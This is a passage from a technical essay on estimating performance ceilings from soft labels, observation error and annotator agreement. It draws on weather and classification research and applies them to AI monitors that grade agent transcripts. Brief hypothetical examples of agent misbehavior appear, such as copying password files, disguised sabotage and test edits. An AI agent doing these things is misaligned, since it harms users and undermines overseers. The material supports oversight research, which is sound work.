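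The adjusted forecasts had 86% less error at day ten on average, and the worst case improved by 77%. The forecasts fitted to 32 days kept a correlation above 0.6 with the observed departures from normal, a common threshold for useful skill, until day 27.5. The adjustments were about the size of typical errors in estimates of current weather. If the two-week limit means that no starting state can produce a skillful forecast beyond two weeks, these results seem to refute it.

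These results don't show that anyone can forecast a month ahead. The search used the weather it was supposed to predict, and Vonich and Hakim have no way to find such starting states in real time. It was also unclear whether the adjustments corrected errors in the estimated state of the atmosphere or merely offset GraphCast's faults. When Vonich and Hakim fed the adjusted states to a second model, Pangu-Weather, its error fell by at most 21%, on day four, compared with 62% for GraphCast on the same day. Part of the gap may come from the transfer, since Pangu-Weather uses a finer grid and accepts only some of the adjusted data.

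A follow-up casts more doubt on the longer limit. In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) adjusted the model instead of the starting state, separately for each of 36 start times. A correction with 90,112 trainable parameters, about 0.25% of GraphCast's total, cut the day-ten error by 86%, roughly as much as changing the starting state had. The improvement in the forecast therefore can't show whether the starting state or the model was wrong. They then adjusted both together, but accepted a change to the starting state only if it also helped Pangu-Weather. The new starting states alone reduced GraphCast's error by 31%, compared with 79% without that condition.

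Vonich and Hakim now say they are unsure whether the 30-day result shows a longer forecasting limit, because they can't tell where meaningful correction becomes overfitting. The two-week estimate is still open to challenge, but a fit made with hindsight is weak evidence against it. Similarly, if a developer rewrote a monitor's prompt until it scored well on one set of transcripts, the final score would be weak evidence that the monitor could do as well on new ones.

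### The signal-to-noise paradox

Climate forecasts are a clearer case of a model-based ceiling being too low. Forecasters run a climate model many times from slightly different starting conditions and average the runs. The average keeps what the runs have in common (the signal) and cancels much of what differs between them (the noise). A perfect-model estimate of the ceiling is how well this average predicts one of the model's own runs.

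Scaife and Smith's *A signal-to-noise paradox in climate science* (2018) discusses a paradox in which the average of a set of model runs correlates better with the real climate than with the individual runs. A conference abstract, *A Signal to Noise Paradox in Climate Predictions*, links the problem particularly to forecasts of winter circulation over the North Atlantic and concludes that the real world is more predictable than the models. *Signal‐to‐noise errors in free‐running atmospheric simulations* (Cottrell, Screen and Scaife, 2024) describes the paradox as widespread across models, timescales and climate variables.

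The arithmetic is less strange than the name. Suppose that a predictable signal accounts for 36% of the variation in real winters. A forecaster who knew the signal exactly would have a correlation of √0.36, or 0.6, with the outcome. Now suppose a model gets the ups and downs of the signal right but makes it too weak, so that it accounts for only 4% of the variation between the model's winters. The correlations look like this:

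| | With the real outcome | With another run of the model |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Average of 10 runs | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| Average of 100 runs | 0.54 | 0.18 |
| Average of unlimited runs | 0.60 | 0.20 |

The perfect-model ceiling is a correlation of 0.20, but the same model's forecasts can reach a correlation of 0.60 with observations. Correlation doesn't depend on the size of the signal, so averaging enough runs recovers the pattern even though the signal is too weak in each run. *The Signal-to-Noise Paradox for Interannual Surface Atmospheric Temperature Predictions* shows that the paradox is expected when the predicted signal is relatively weaker in models than in observations. In slides for a climate workshop, Smith (2020) concludes that model ensembles don't give an upper limit on predictability in such cases.

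Lorenz's lower bound is the skill that forecasts actually achieve. If that skill is reliably above an estimated ceiling, the ceiling is too low. An estimate that is too high is harder to catch, because actual skill can fall below a correct ceiling too.

A model's faults distort any ceiling computed from it, including when the model is a judge that grades transcripts. Suppose a team runs a judge many times on each transcript, and each run is independently right 70% of the time. The majority verdict of enough runs will be right on nearly every transcript, but it will match any single run only about 70% of the time. A team that took 70% as the ceiling would be far too pessimistic. If the judge makes the same mistakes on every run, it agrees with itself 100% of the time, and the team would put the ceiling at 100% despite those mistakes.

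### Scoring against faulty observations

Even a perfect forecast gets an imperfect score if the observations are wrong. For example, British weather stations usually record the temperature ten minutes before the hour, while forecasts are for the hour. Mittermaier and Stephenson (2015), in *Inherent Bounds on Forecast Accuracy due to Observation Uncertainty*, calculated from minute-by-minute readings at Heathrow in June 2013 that this ten-minute gap alone would give a perfect forecast an average error of 0.22°C. Forecasters can correct for the part of this error that comes from the regular daily rise and fall in temperature, but 0.13°C is unpredictable. By comparison, the Met Office's adjusted forecasts for Heathrow had an average error of 0.6 to 0.8°C in 2014.

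Bowler (2007), in *Accounting for the effect of observation errors on verification*, sets out how to remove such errors from a score, including a method for yes-or-no forecasts first published in 2006. The method assumes that forecasters know how large observation errors tend to be and that these errors have nothing to do with the forecast or the true value. For root-mean-square error, the correction is a subtraction:

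$$\text{true error}^2 = \text{measured error}^2 - \text{observation error}^2$$

Bowler's wind-speed observations had a typical error of 1.6 m/s, so a forecast with a measured error of 3.0 m/s has a true error of about 2.5 m/s.

Yes-or-no events need more work because observation errors matter most near the threshold. If the event is a wind above 10 m/s, a true wind of 9.5 m/s has a 38% chance of being recorded as an event, while a true wind of 6 m/s has less than a 1% chance. Bowler takes the "yes" forecasts, estimates the spread of true winds from the spread of observed winds, and recounts how many were above the threshold. Repeating these steps for the "no" forecasts completes the corrected table.

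A simpler version with fixed error rates shows the effect. Suppose observers report 90% of real events and also report an event in 2% of cases where none happened. A forecaster's 1,000 forecasts produce this table:

| | Event reported | No event reported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event forecast | 73 | 57 | 130 |
| No event forecast | 35 | 835 | 870 |

If a row has n cases, r reported events and e real events, then r = 0.90e + 0.02(n − e), which rearranges to

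$$e = \frac{r - 0.02n}{0.90 - 0.02}$$

The top row had (73 − 2.6)/0.88 = 80 real events and the bottom row had (35 − 17.4)/0.88 = 20. The forecaster therefore caught 80 of the 100 real events and raised 50 false alarms, not 57.

| | Measured | Measured score of a perfect forecaster | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90.8% | 97.2% | 93.0% |
| True positive rate | 68% | 83% | 80% |
| Critical success index | 0.44 | 0.76 | 0.53 |
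| Peirce score | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.74 |

The middle column is the ceiling. Dividing the measured Peirce score by its ceiling gives 0.61/0.82, or 0.74, which equals the corrected score. This division always gives the corrected Peirce score if the observers' errors are unrelated to the forecasts. It doesn't work for accuracy here because the two kinds of reporting error have different rates. Never forecasting an event would have a measured accuracy of 89.2%, so the forecaster's attainable skill is (90.8 − 89.2)/(97.2 − 89.2), or 20%, while the skill calculated from the corrected table is 30%. Correcting the four counts before computing the scores is safer.

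The correction is accurate only if the error rates are accurate. If observers actually invent events in 3% of quiet cases instead of 2%, the same reports imply about 10 missed events instead of 20, and the true positive rate rises from 80% to 89%. When events are rare, a small error in the false-report rate matters a lot because it applies to so many quiet cases.

Sometimes the observations are too poor to correct. Briggs, Pocernich and Ruppert, in *Incorporating measurement error in skill assessment*, compared pilots' reports of ice on their aircraft with data from specially equipped research planes. Ice was present in 43 of the 53 cases where pilots reported it and in 17 of the 21 where they didn't, about 81% each time. In that small sample, the reports give almost no information about whether ice was present, and the divisor in the formula above would be about 0.002 instead of 0.88.

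Faulty observations can also give the wrong forecaster the better score. *Measuring forecast performance in the presence of observation error* (Ferro, 2017) points out that standard scores for probability forecasts favor forecasts that predict the observations rather than the truth. In the example above, a forecaster who is certain of an event would get the best expected score by forecasting 90%, because observers miss one event in ten. Ferro's corrected scores remove this incentive, and their expected value is the score the forecast would get against the truth.

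All of this requires an estimate of the observation error, which Bowler says is difficult to obtain. Forecasts can instead be scored against the "analysis", a best estimate of the actual weather that combines observations with a recent model forecast, but this can make them look more accurate than they are. Bowler estimated that the analysis had a smaller wind error than the raw observations (0.6 m/s instead of 1.6), but that its errors had a correlation of 0.83 with those of a 12-hour forecast. Because the two tend to be wrong in the same direction, a forecast with a true error of 1.5 m/s would appear to have an error of only about 1.1 m/s. If their errors were unrelated, the measured error would be 1.6 m/s.

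## Estimating the lowest possible error from soft labels

When several people label the same case, the split in their answers gives a soft label. Since 2022, several groups have used soft labels to estimate performance ceilings for image recognition, paper acceptance and emotion labeling. The calculation takes one line, and nearly all of the difficulty is in getting soft labels that are accurate enough.

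### The estimator

The method of Ishida and colleagues starts from the identity for the Bayes error, the average of min(η, 1 − η). They replace each η with the soft label c of that case and average over n cases:

$$\text{estimated Bayes error} = \frac{\min(c_1,\, 1-c_1) + \dots + \min(c_n,\, 1-c_n)}{n}$$

Three cases with soft labels of 0.95, 0.6 and 0.2 contribute 0.05, 0.4 and 0.2, which average to an estimated Bayes error of about 22%. If the soft labels are exact and the cases are a random sample, each term's expected value is the Bayes error, so the average is an unbiased estimate. It also converges quickly because no term can exceed 0.5. With 95% confidence, the estimate is within 2.1 percentage points of the true value for 1,000 cases and within 0.7 points for 10,000.

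The calculation doesn't use the inputs or a trained model, so a hospital could apply it to its doctors' stated confidence without storing patient records. In simulations by Ishida and colleagues, using a classifier's own probabilities instead of labelers' confidence usually underestimated the lowest possible error, because neural networks tend to be overconfident. Using a monitor's own suspicion scores could make its performance ceiling look too high in the same way.

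A second version needs only positive cases, which might suit a team that has a file of confirmed incidents. For each one, the team needs r, the probability that a case with those inputs is positive, and it needs the base rate from some other source:

$$\text{Bayes error} = \text{base rate} \times \left(1 - \text{average of } \max\left(0,\, 2 - \tfrac{1}{r}\right)\right)$$

In the earlier two-case example, copying a password file was misbehavior 90% of the time, editing a test was misbehavior 30% of the time, and the base rate was 60%. Three quarters of the misbehavior involves password files. Each of these cases contributes 2 − 1/0.9, or 0.89, and each test case contributes zero. The average over all misbehavior is 0.67, so the Bayes error is 0.6 × (1 − 0.67), or 20%, as before.

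### Images and conference papers

The first test used CIFAR-10H, in which about 50 people labeled each of 10,000 small images. Ishida and colleagues merged the ten classes into two in four ways, such as animals against artifacts. In all four, an image model called a Vision Transformer had an error rate below the estimated Bayes error.

Ishida and colleagues first suspected that the model had overfitted to the test images, so they tried one test set without near-copies of training images and another made of new images. The model's error rose, especially on the new images, but stayed below the estimate. The mismatch described earlier explained this better, since the CIFAR-10H labelers had seen only shrunken images. When the model was instead scored against answers drawn at random from those labelers, its error was about equal to the estimate or slightly higher.

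Newly collected labels for Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grayscale pictures of clothing, gave an estimated Bayes error of 3.48%. A standard network had an error of 3.85% against the same labels, so it had little room to improve.

Jeong, Cardone and Dytso, in *Demystifying the Optimal Performance of Multi-Class Classification*, extended the method to any number of classes. The best answer is then the most probable class, so each case contributes one minus the largest class probability. Their estimates rise with the number of classes:

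| | 2 classes | 3 classes | 10 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H | 0.5% | 1.8% | 4.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 3.5% | 9.3% | 28.3% |

The best published models had ten-class errors of 0.5% on CIFAR-10 and 3.1% on Fashion-MNIST, far below these supposed limits. Jeong and colleagues suggest overfitting to the test set or mistakes by non-expert labelers as explanations. Overfitting seems unlikely to explain a ninefold gap. The published models were scored against the original labels, and the new labelers were probably much less certain about blurry clothes than whoever assigned those labels.

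Ishida and colleagues estimated the Bayes error for predicting whether papers are accepted at ICLR, a large machine learning conference. They averaged the reviewers' scores for each paper, giving more weight to confident reviewers, and fitted a curve that turns the average into a probability of acceptance. The estimated error was lowest for 2017, at 6.8%, and highest for 2022, at 9.6%.

Ushio and colleagues later collected 32,829 ICLR papers and used the acceptance rate among papers with a given average score as the soft label. The resulting Bayes error is an estimate of the lowest error possible when predicting the conference's decision from that score alone. They described it as the chance that an ideal reviewer rejects a good paper or accepts a bad one. That seems too strong, because someone who also read the reviews might do better, and because the conference's decision is counted as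 correct, so the estimate can't measure how often good papers are rejected.

### Too few labels per case

Few datasets have 50 labels per case. With three or five, the share of positive votes is only a rough guess at η, and the errors in these guesses don't cancel out. Suppose three people label a case on which opinion is evenly split. A quarter of the time all three agree, and the case contributes zero to the estimate. Otherwise they split two to one, and it contributes 1/3. The expected contribution is 0.75 × 1/3 = 0.25, half the true value of 0.5.

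The bias is much smaller for cases where most people agree:

| Labels per case | η = 50% (truth 0.50) | η = 70% (truth 0.30) | η = 90% (truth 0.10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.10 |
| 50 | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

With three labels, the expected contribution is always η(1 − η). In the two-case monitoring example, this gives an estimated Bayes error of 15% instead of 20%. The accuracy ceiling then looks like 85% instead of 80%, and the monitor with 75% accuracy appears to achieve 60% of the attainable skill instead of 75%.

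Ushio and colleagues proved that this bias always points downward, so too few labels make the ceiling look too high on average, never too low. With m labels, the bias for one case is at most the smaller of

$$\frac{\eta(1-\eta)}{m\,|2\eta-1|} \quad\text{and}\quad \sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2m}}$$

The first expression is smaller for clear cases, and it is inversely proportional to the number of labels. The second is smaller when opinion is nearly evenly split, and it is inversely proportional to the square root of that number. Ten times as many labels therefore cut the limit on the bias tenfold for clear cases but only about threefold for the closest ones.

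For CIFAR-10H, Ishida and colleagues' upper bound on the bias was 0.557, which is uninformative because a two-class Bayes error can't exceed 0.5. Ushio and colleagues lowered the bound to 0.00276, but their calculation assumes that the Bayes error is at most 0.0005, the Vision Transformer's error rate on the original labels. The Bayes error estimated from the CIFAR-10H labels is about 0.005, and with that figure the same formula gives a bound of about 0.0095, nearly twice the estimate itself. The actual bias is probably much smaller, since it was below the theoretical bound in all of Ushio and colleagues' simulations.

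Ishida and colleagues have a way to remove the bias completely, but it requires knowing which answer is more likely for each case. The share of votes against that answer is then an unbiased estimate of the lowest possible error on that case, even with one vote per case. However, anyone who knows the more likely answer for every case already has the best possible classifier, and the corrected estimate is that classifier's measured error.

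Without such help, three labels per case may not contain enough information to find the Bayes error, however many cases there are. Consider two sets of transcripts, each with equal numbers of violations and non-violations:

- In the first set, half of the transcripts are obvious and annotators are evenly divided on the rest. The Bayes error is 25%.
- In the second set, every transcript is mildly contentious, with 85.4% of annotators favoring one answer. The Bayes error is 14.6%.

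With three annotators, both sets produce unanimous votes on 62.5% of transcripts and two-to-one splits on the rest. The soft-label estimate of the lowest possible error is 12.5% for both sets, which is too low in each case. Five annotators would be unanimous on 53% of the first set and 45% of the second, so their votes could distinguish the sets if the sample were large enough.

These two sets are the extremes. If two labels of the same case disagree with probability D, then

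$$\frac{1-\sqrt{1-2D}}{2} \;\le\; \text{Bayes error} \;\le\; D$$

In both sets D is 25%, which gives the range from 14.6% to 25%.

### Older methods that use inputs and single labels

Thomas Cover and Peter Hart derived the same bounds in 1967 without using repeated labels. They studied a classifier that copies the label of the most similar earlier case. With unlimited data, the most similar case is practically identical, so the classifier's error rate is the rate at which two labels of the same case disagree.

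Researchers have since developed many other ways to estimate the Bayes error from inputs with one label each. Some measure how much the positive and negative cases overlap, but most of these give only upper or lower bounds. One that gives an exact figure requires knowing limits on the data's density, which are usually unknown. Another method trains a generative model of the data and computes that model's Bayes error, but this takes too much memory for high-dimensional inputs.

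These methods are attractive because single labels are cheap to collect. But they need either a good measure of similarity or a good model of the inputs, and both are hard to get for agent transcripts. Two nearly identical transcripts can differ by one command that turns routine work into sabotage.

### Soft labels on the wrong scale

Collecting more labels doesn't correct systematic errors in the soft labels. Jeong and colleagues, for example, estimated a Bayes error of about 31% for predicting whether a viewer will like a film. They rescaled ratings of 0.5 to 5 stars to run from 0 to 1 and treated the results as probabilities. A film that every viewer gave four stars would have an estimated error of 22%, even though nobody disagreed about it. A team that divided a judge's ten-point suspicion scores by ten and treated them as probabilities would have the same problem.

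The estimated Bayes error is too high when labels are underconfident and too low when they are overconfident. In one simulation by Ushio and colleagues with underconfident labelers, adding more labelers made the estimate worse, presumably because the downward bias from having few labels had offset part of the upward error.

Ushio and colleagues show that calibrating soft labels, so that, for example, 70% of the cases labeled 0.7 are positive, doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate of the Bayes error. Suppose that half of all cases are positive and anyone can tell which ones. A soft label of 0.5 for every case is perfectly calibrated, because half the cases are positive, but it gives an estimated Bayes error of 50% when the true value is zero.

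In general, calibrated soft labels give the Bayes error of someone who sees only the soft label, as in the ICLR example. Throwing away information can't lower the Bayes error, so this mistake makes the performance ceiling look too low.

Ushio and colleagues recommend a particular method, isotonic calibration, which needs one trustworthy yes-or-no label per case as well as the soft label. It works like this:

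1. Sort the cases by soft label, from lowest to highest.
2. Write down their yes-or-no labels in that order, for instance 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1.
3. Find the sequence that never decreases and is closest to these labels in squared error. Here the 1 and 0 in the middle are out of order, so both become 0.5, giving 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1.
4. Put these values into the original formula. The estimate is (0.5 + 0.5)/6, or 17%.

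The result equals the share of yes-or-no labels that the best single cutoff on the soft labels gets wrong, which is one in six here. So the method uses only the order of the soft labels, not their exact values.

If that order is right, the estimate slowly approaches the true Bayes error as the number of cases grows. Halving the guaranteed limit on the estimate's error can take eight times as many cases. Random noise in the soft labels, such as from having few annotators, can add an error that extra cases don't remove.

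The method cannot correct soft labels that rank examples in the wrong order. Suppose annotators are consistently less suspicious of sabotage with a polite explanation than of a clumsy but permitted test edit. No cutoff on their soft labels can flag the sabotage without also flagging the permitted edit, so the estimated Bayes error stays too high even if a careful monitor could tell the two apart.

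Ushio and colleagues used a test called FeeBee to compare calibration methods on real data, where the true Bayes error is unknown. The test replaces a known share of labels with coin flips. If that share is 20%, the Bayes error becomes 10% plus 80% of its old value, and the test penalizes estimates outside the range this allows. Isotonic calibration and Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve, did well on most datasets. Beta calibration, which fits a more flexible curve, had a penalty of 0.088 on Fashion-MNIST, compared with 0.002 for isotonic calibration. It also did poorly in a simulation where the distortion was exactly the kind it was designed to undo.

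### Balanced error and ROC AUC

The Bayes error is not very informative when misbehavior is rare. Suppose 2% of transcripts look suspicious, and 40% of those contain misbehavior, compared with only 0.2% of the rest. Even a suspicious transcript is more likely to be benign, so the most accurate policy is never to flag anything. The accuracy ceiling is then 99.0%, the same as the floor, and attainable skill is undefined.

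Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2026), in *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC*, derive soft-label estimators for two metrics that don't have this problem. One is ROC AUC, and the other is the balanced error rate, the average of the miss rate and the false positive rate. With base rate θ, the lowest possible balanced error is

$$\frac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\min\left(\frac{\eta}{\theta},\; \frac{1-\eta}{1-\theta}\right)\right]$$

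In this example, the lowest possible balanced error is 10.4%, which corresponds to a Peirce score of 0.79. A monitor reaches it by flagging the suspicious 2%, which catches 80% of the misbehavior at a false positive rate of 1.2%.

The estimate for ROC AUC needs much more data when positives are rare. With 10,000 exact soft labels and a known base rate, it is guaranteed with 95% confidence to be within 0.04 of the true value at a base rate of 50%, but only within 0.19 at a base rate of 1%. An operator who can assign a weight to each kind of error has another option, because *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (Sharma, Koç and colleagues, 2026) extends the estimator to unequal weights.

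### Emotion, irony and offensiveness

In August 2026, Inoshita studied data with few annotators, distorted labels and careless answers. The main dataset, GoEmotions, contains short online comments, each labeled with 27 possible emotions or as neutral by an average of 3.4 annotators. Inoshita grouped the labels into seven classes and tested a public classifier, whose answer differed from a randomly chosen annotator's 38.8% of the time. Inoshita wanted to estimate how much of this error a perfect classifier could avoid.

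One approach goes through entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. A label that everyone agrees on has an entropy of zero, and a fair coin flip has an entropy of one bit. Fano's inequality turns entropy into a minimum error. For a case with entropy H, K possible labels and a classifier that is wrong with probability e,

$$H \le h(e) + e \log_2(K-1)$$

where h(e) is the entropy of an event with probability e. The right-hand side is the most uncertainty that can remain once the classifier has answered. It takes h(e) bits to settle whether the answer is wrong and, if it is, at most log₂(K − 1) bits to settle which other label is right. If e is so small that the right-hand side is below H, no classifier can achieve it.

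Suppose that 60% of annotators would label a comment as joy and 40% as surprise. The entropy of this label distribution is 0.97 bits, and with seven classes Fano's inequality gives a minimum error of about 14%. The true minimum is 40%, because the best answer is joy and 40% of annotators disagree. With only two classes, the inequality gives exactly 40%. Inoshita therefore bases the main ceiling on one minus the largest class probability and reports Fano's bound as a separately derived check.

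**Correcting for few annotators.** Entropy estimated from a few labels is too low, for the same reason that the Bayes error is. If seven emotions are equally likely, the true entropy is 2.8 bits, but an estimate from three labels can't exceed 1.6 bits and is on average 1.5 bits too low. Inoshita compares two corrections. One is NSB, a standard estimator for small samples. The other is a mixture model that learns from the whole dataset how annotators tend to split, including which emotions they often confuse, and adjusts each comment's votes toward those patterns.

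In a simulation with three labels per item and a true minimum error of 26.1%, the uncorrected estimate was 7.2 percentage points too low and the NSB estimate was 6.4 points too high. The mixture model's estimate was off by only 0.1 points, but the simulated data came from the family of distributions that the model assumes, so the model may do worse on real comments. Even with this advantage, its 95% intervals contained the true value in only 75 of 100 simulated datasets. The range between the uncorrected and NSB estimates contained it in all 100.

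**Removing careless answers.** Some disagreement comes from inattentive annotators, which Inoshita doesn't want to count as ambiguity. In the noise model, each annotator gives a considered answer most of the time and a random one otherwise. The model estimates how often each annotator answers at random by comparing their answers with those of the other annotators across many comments.

With so few labels per comment, the model can't reliably distinguish carelessness from real disagreement. In a simulation with realistic numbers of annotators, it estimated that 37.5% of answers were random when the true figure was 21.2%. Removing this much noise makes the estimated minimum error too low. Inoshita therefore treats the estimate that removes noise but doesn't correct for the small number of annotators as a conservative lower bound.

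Inoshita also splits each comment's annotators into two groups, one to estimate the minimum error and one to score the classifier, so that no vote counts toward both. The table gives the estimated minimum error as a share of the classifier's actual error, so 100% would mean the classifier could not improve.

| | Classifier's error | Conservative bound | Mixture model | NSB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
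| Emotion (GoEmotions, seven classes) | 38.8% | 39% | 99% | up to 103% |
| Offensiveness | 33.2% | 41% | 64% | 62% |
| Irony | 38.8% | 36% | 67% | 60% |

Grouping the emotions into four classes instead gives a conservative bound of 38%, the low end of the 38% to 103% range mentioned earlier. Inoshita treats figures above 100% as a warning that the estimated minimum error is too high.

The minimum error estimated from soft labels depends on the estimator. When Inoshita treated each emotion as a separate yes-or-no question, the method of Ishida and colleagues and a simplified version of the isotonic method both gave 2.7%, the same as the uncorrected estimate. The correction for few annotators raised the estimate to 3.7%, and NSB gave 11.2%.

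Three models fine-tuned on emotion labels, including a larger one, all had errors between 38.2% and 38.8%. This is weak evidence that the limit is close to 38%, because models trained on similar labels may share the same fixable mistakes.

Inoshita accepts only claims that hold at the conservative end under every setting tried. The lowest irreducible share of the classifier's error on GoEmotions was just under 34%, so the only claim Inoshita accepts is that at least about 33% of that error is irreducible. This applies to a classifier that is given only the comment's text and is scored against a random annotator. A model given more information about the writer could do better.

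Removing noise also narrowed the gap between the tasks. The minimum error was 20.6% to 26.1% for irony and 17.3% to 21.2% for offensiveness before noise removal, and the conservative bounds were 13.9% and 13.7% afterward. Irony may be no more ambiguous than offensiveness, and annotators may have labeled it less carefully. But the noise model performed badly in simulation, so removing the noise may also have removed some of the real difference.

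### Reporting a range

A developer who publishes a single ceiling has in effect chosen an estimator without telling the reader. It would be better to give a range and state which estimator produced each end, how many labels each case had, and how the monitor was scored.

On the two sets of transcripts that three annotators couldn't tell apart, a monitor might disagree with a random annotator 30% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The uncorrected soft-label estimate of the Bayes error, 12.5%, would then give an attainable skill of (50 − 30)/(50 − 12.5), or 53%. The bounds based on pairwise disagreement would give 57% to 80%. A fair report would give this range and mention that it comes from three labels per transcript.

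More labels per case narrow the range. On BRIGHTER, an emotion dataset with 8.5 annotators per English text, the gap between the uncorrected estimate and NSB was about 5 percentage points, compared with 10 points on GoEmotions with four classes.

A team with a fixed budget should therefore probably label fewer transcripts more times when it wants to estimate the ceiling. With 15,000 labels split among 5,000 transcripts, three each, the estimate for an evenly split transcript is 25 points too low on average. With 500 transcripts and 30 labels each, that bias falls to 7 points, and the sampling error is still at most about 3 points with 95% confidence.

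## Does agreement between human labelers cap a model's score?

Many researchers use a simpler ceiling than any of these estimates, the rate at which human labelers agree with one another. They reason that if people agree on only 80% of cases, nobody should expect a computer to do better. The computational linguists Resnik and Lin wrote that agreement between humans "defines the upper limit on our ability to measure automated performance". Boguslav and Cohen (2017) collected six such statements in *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance*. They and a professional search service looked for a source that had established the claim and found none.

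### The evidence from Twitter

The best case for the claim that labeler agreement caps a model's score comes from Mozetič, Grčar and Smailović (2016), in *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification*. Their annotators labeled more than 1.6 million tweets in 13 languages as negative, neutral or positive. About 15% of the tweets were labeled twice, either by the same person or by two different people. Mozetič and colleagues could therefore compare how well people agreed with themselves, how well they agreed with each other, and how well a classifier trained on the labels reproduced them. They measured all three with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

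Self-agreement was above 0.6 in most languages, and agreement between people was almost always lower. The classifier usually came lower still:

| | Agreement between annotators | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Italian Facebook comments | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| English tweets | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| Polish tweets | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| Slovenian tweets | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| Bulgarian tweets | 0.37 | 0.38 |

The Polish classifier improved until it had about 150,000 training tweets, then leveled off just below the agreement between annotators. The Slovenian one did the same at 70,000. Mozetič and colleagues concluded that annotator agreement is an approximate upper bound on classifier performance, and that further labeling isn't worthwhile once a classifier gets close to it.

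Mozetič and colleagues' own data contain exceptions to this limit. The classifiers scored higher than the agreement between annotators in Bulgarian and German, and slightly higher on a set of tweets about stocks. On another metric, F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall), the Polish and Slovenian classifiers did too. Mozetič and colleagues say that agreement below 0.4, as in Bulgarian and German, is too low to be a useful guide, and that too few of the stock tweets had two labels. But setting aside the cases that exceed the limit makes it less convincing as a limit. All of the classifiers were also fairly simple by today's standards, so their scores may have plateaued because of the classifiers' own limitations rather than disagreement between annotators.

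The German tweets show why the source of disagreement matters. Two people labeled over 90% of them. Their self-agreement was 0.59 and 0.76, but the agreement between annotators was only 0.34, so much of the disagreement came from lasting differences in judgment and not from carelessness. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) proves that, for yes-or-no questions, subtracting the same-person disagreement rate from the different-person rate isolates these lasting differences. If two people disagree on 18% of cases and each contradicts their own earlier answer on 5%, lasting differences account for the other 13 points. (This only works if people judge the case afresh the second time instead of remembering their answer.)

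### Why a model can beat the agreement rate

Suppose two labelers answer yes-or-no questions, and each is independently right 90% of the time. They are both right on 81% of cases and both wrong on 1%, so they agree on 82%. A perfect model would agree with each labeler on 90%, which is higher because only the labeler's mistakes would cause disagreement.

A model can exceed the labelers' 82% agreement rate without being perfect. By the earlier formula for flipped labels, a model whose errors are unrelated to the labelers' errors matches each of them on more than 82% of cases whenever its true accuracy is above 90%. The labelers in this example are 90% accurate, so such a model scores above their agreement rate only when it is more accurate than they are.

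A similar argument works even when no answer is objectively right. Suppose a share m of labelers favor the more popular of two answers to a question. A model that gives the popular answer matches a random labeler with probability m. Two random labelers match with probability m² + (1 − m)², which is never more than m. The agreement rate is therefore a lower limit on the best possible score against a random labeler, not an upper one. The previous section's bounds based on pairwise disagreement give an upper limit, so for 82% agreement the best possible score is between 82% and 90%. This assumes that the labelers are random members of one pool, that they answer independently, and that they see only what the model sees.

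Treating labeler agreement as the ceiling can greatly overstate how close a model is to its best attainable score. In the ForesightSafety-SAGE check described earlier, using the annotators' 80% agreement instead of the correct 90% ceiling would have raised the judge's share of attainable skill from 70% to 94%.

### Systems above the supposed limit

Boguslav and Cohen found 20 systems, in six papers, that scored higher than the agreement between annotators. The tasks ranged from finding medical terms in clinical notes to detecting lies in trial testimony. The median system scored 0.84, compared with a median agreement of 0.75.

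These 20 systems don't show how common the result is, because Boguslav and Cohen searched specifically for examples of it. They also compared the systems' F1 scores with kappa between human labelers. The two measures are equivalent when chance agreement is close to zero, as in picking out short phrases from long documents, but otherwise kappa is usually lower. This difference may explain why some of the systems came out ahead.

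Even when people and models are graded the same way, the choice of metric can change which scores higher. In *HistoBreastCAD*, a study of breast tissue images, two human readers had a kappa of 0.51 with each other, while the best model had a kappa of 0.32 with the first reader. On a weighted kappa, which penalizes large mistakes more than small ones, the model scored 0.67 and the readers 0.62.

Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, avoided these complications by simulating both the cases and the annotators. Each case in their first experiment was a single number x drawn from a bell curve, and each annotator called it positive with probability 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which is 73% at x = 1. Two annotators each labeled half of the 1,000 training cases, and both labeled the same 100 test cases. Richie and colleagues fitted a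 simple model, logistic regression, to the training labels and repeated the whole process 100 times.

| | F1 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators with each other | 0.58 | 0.16 |
| Model with annotators | 0.67 | 0.35 |

The model did better because it always gave the likelier answer, while each annotator was in effect flipping a weighted coin. When both answers are equally common, as they are here, the range above puts the ceiling on the model's kappa between the annotators' kappa and its square root, or 0.16 to 0.40. The model's 0.35 falls within this range.

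If alpha behaves roughly the same way, the ceiling for Polish tweets could have been as high as √0.57, or 0.76. A classifier that scored 0.54 might then have had a lot of room to improve.

The second experiment was more complicated and tested 54 settings. Richie and colleagues varied how much the annotators' thresholds differed and how consistently they applied them. In some settings, the annotators also used a second clue that the model didn't have, or the model picked its answers partly at random. On average, the model beat the annotators' agreement in 46 of the 54 settings. In the other eight, the annotators had the extra clue, and in seven of those the model's answers were also partly random.

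Giving the two annotators different thresholds increased the model's lead, because the model learned a threshold between theirs and so agreed with each annotator more than they agreed with each other. This raises the model's score without making it more correct. If one annotator's threshold was right, the model's is worse.

The more important complication for monitors is that annotators who read an agent's full log can agree about things a monitor can't see if it gets only a summary. Their agreement rate may then be higher than any score the monitor could achieve.

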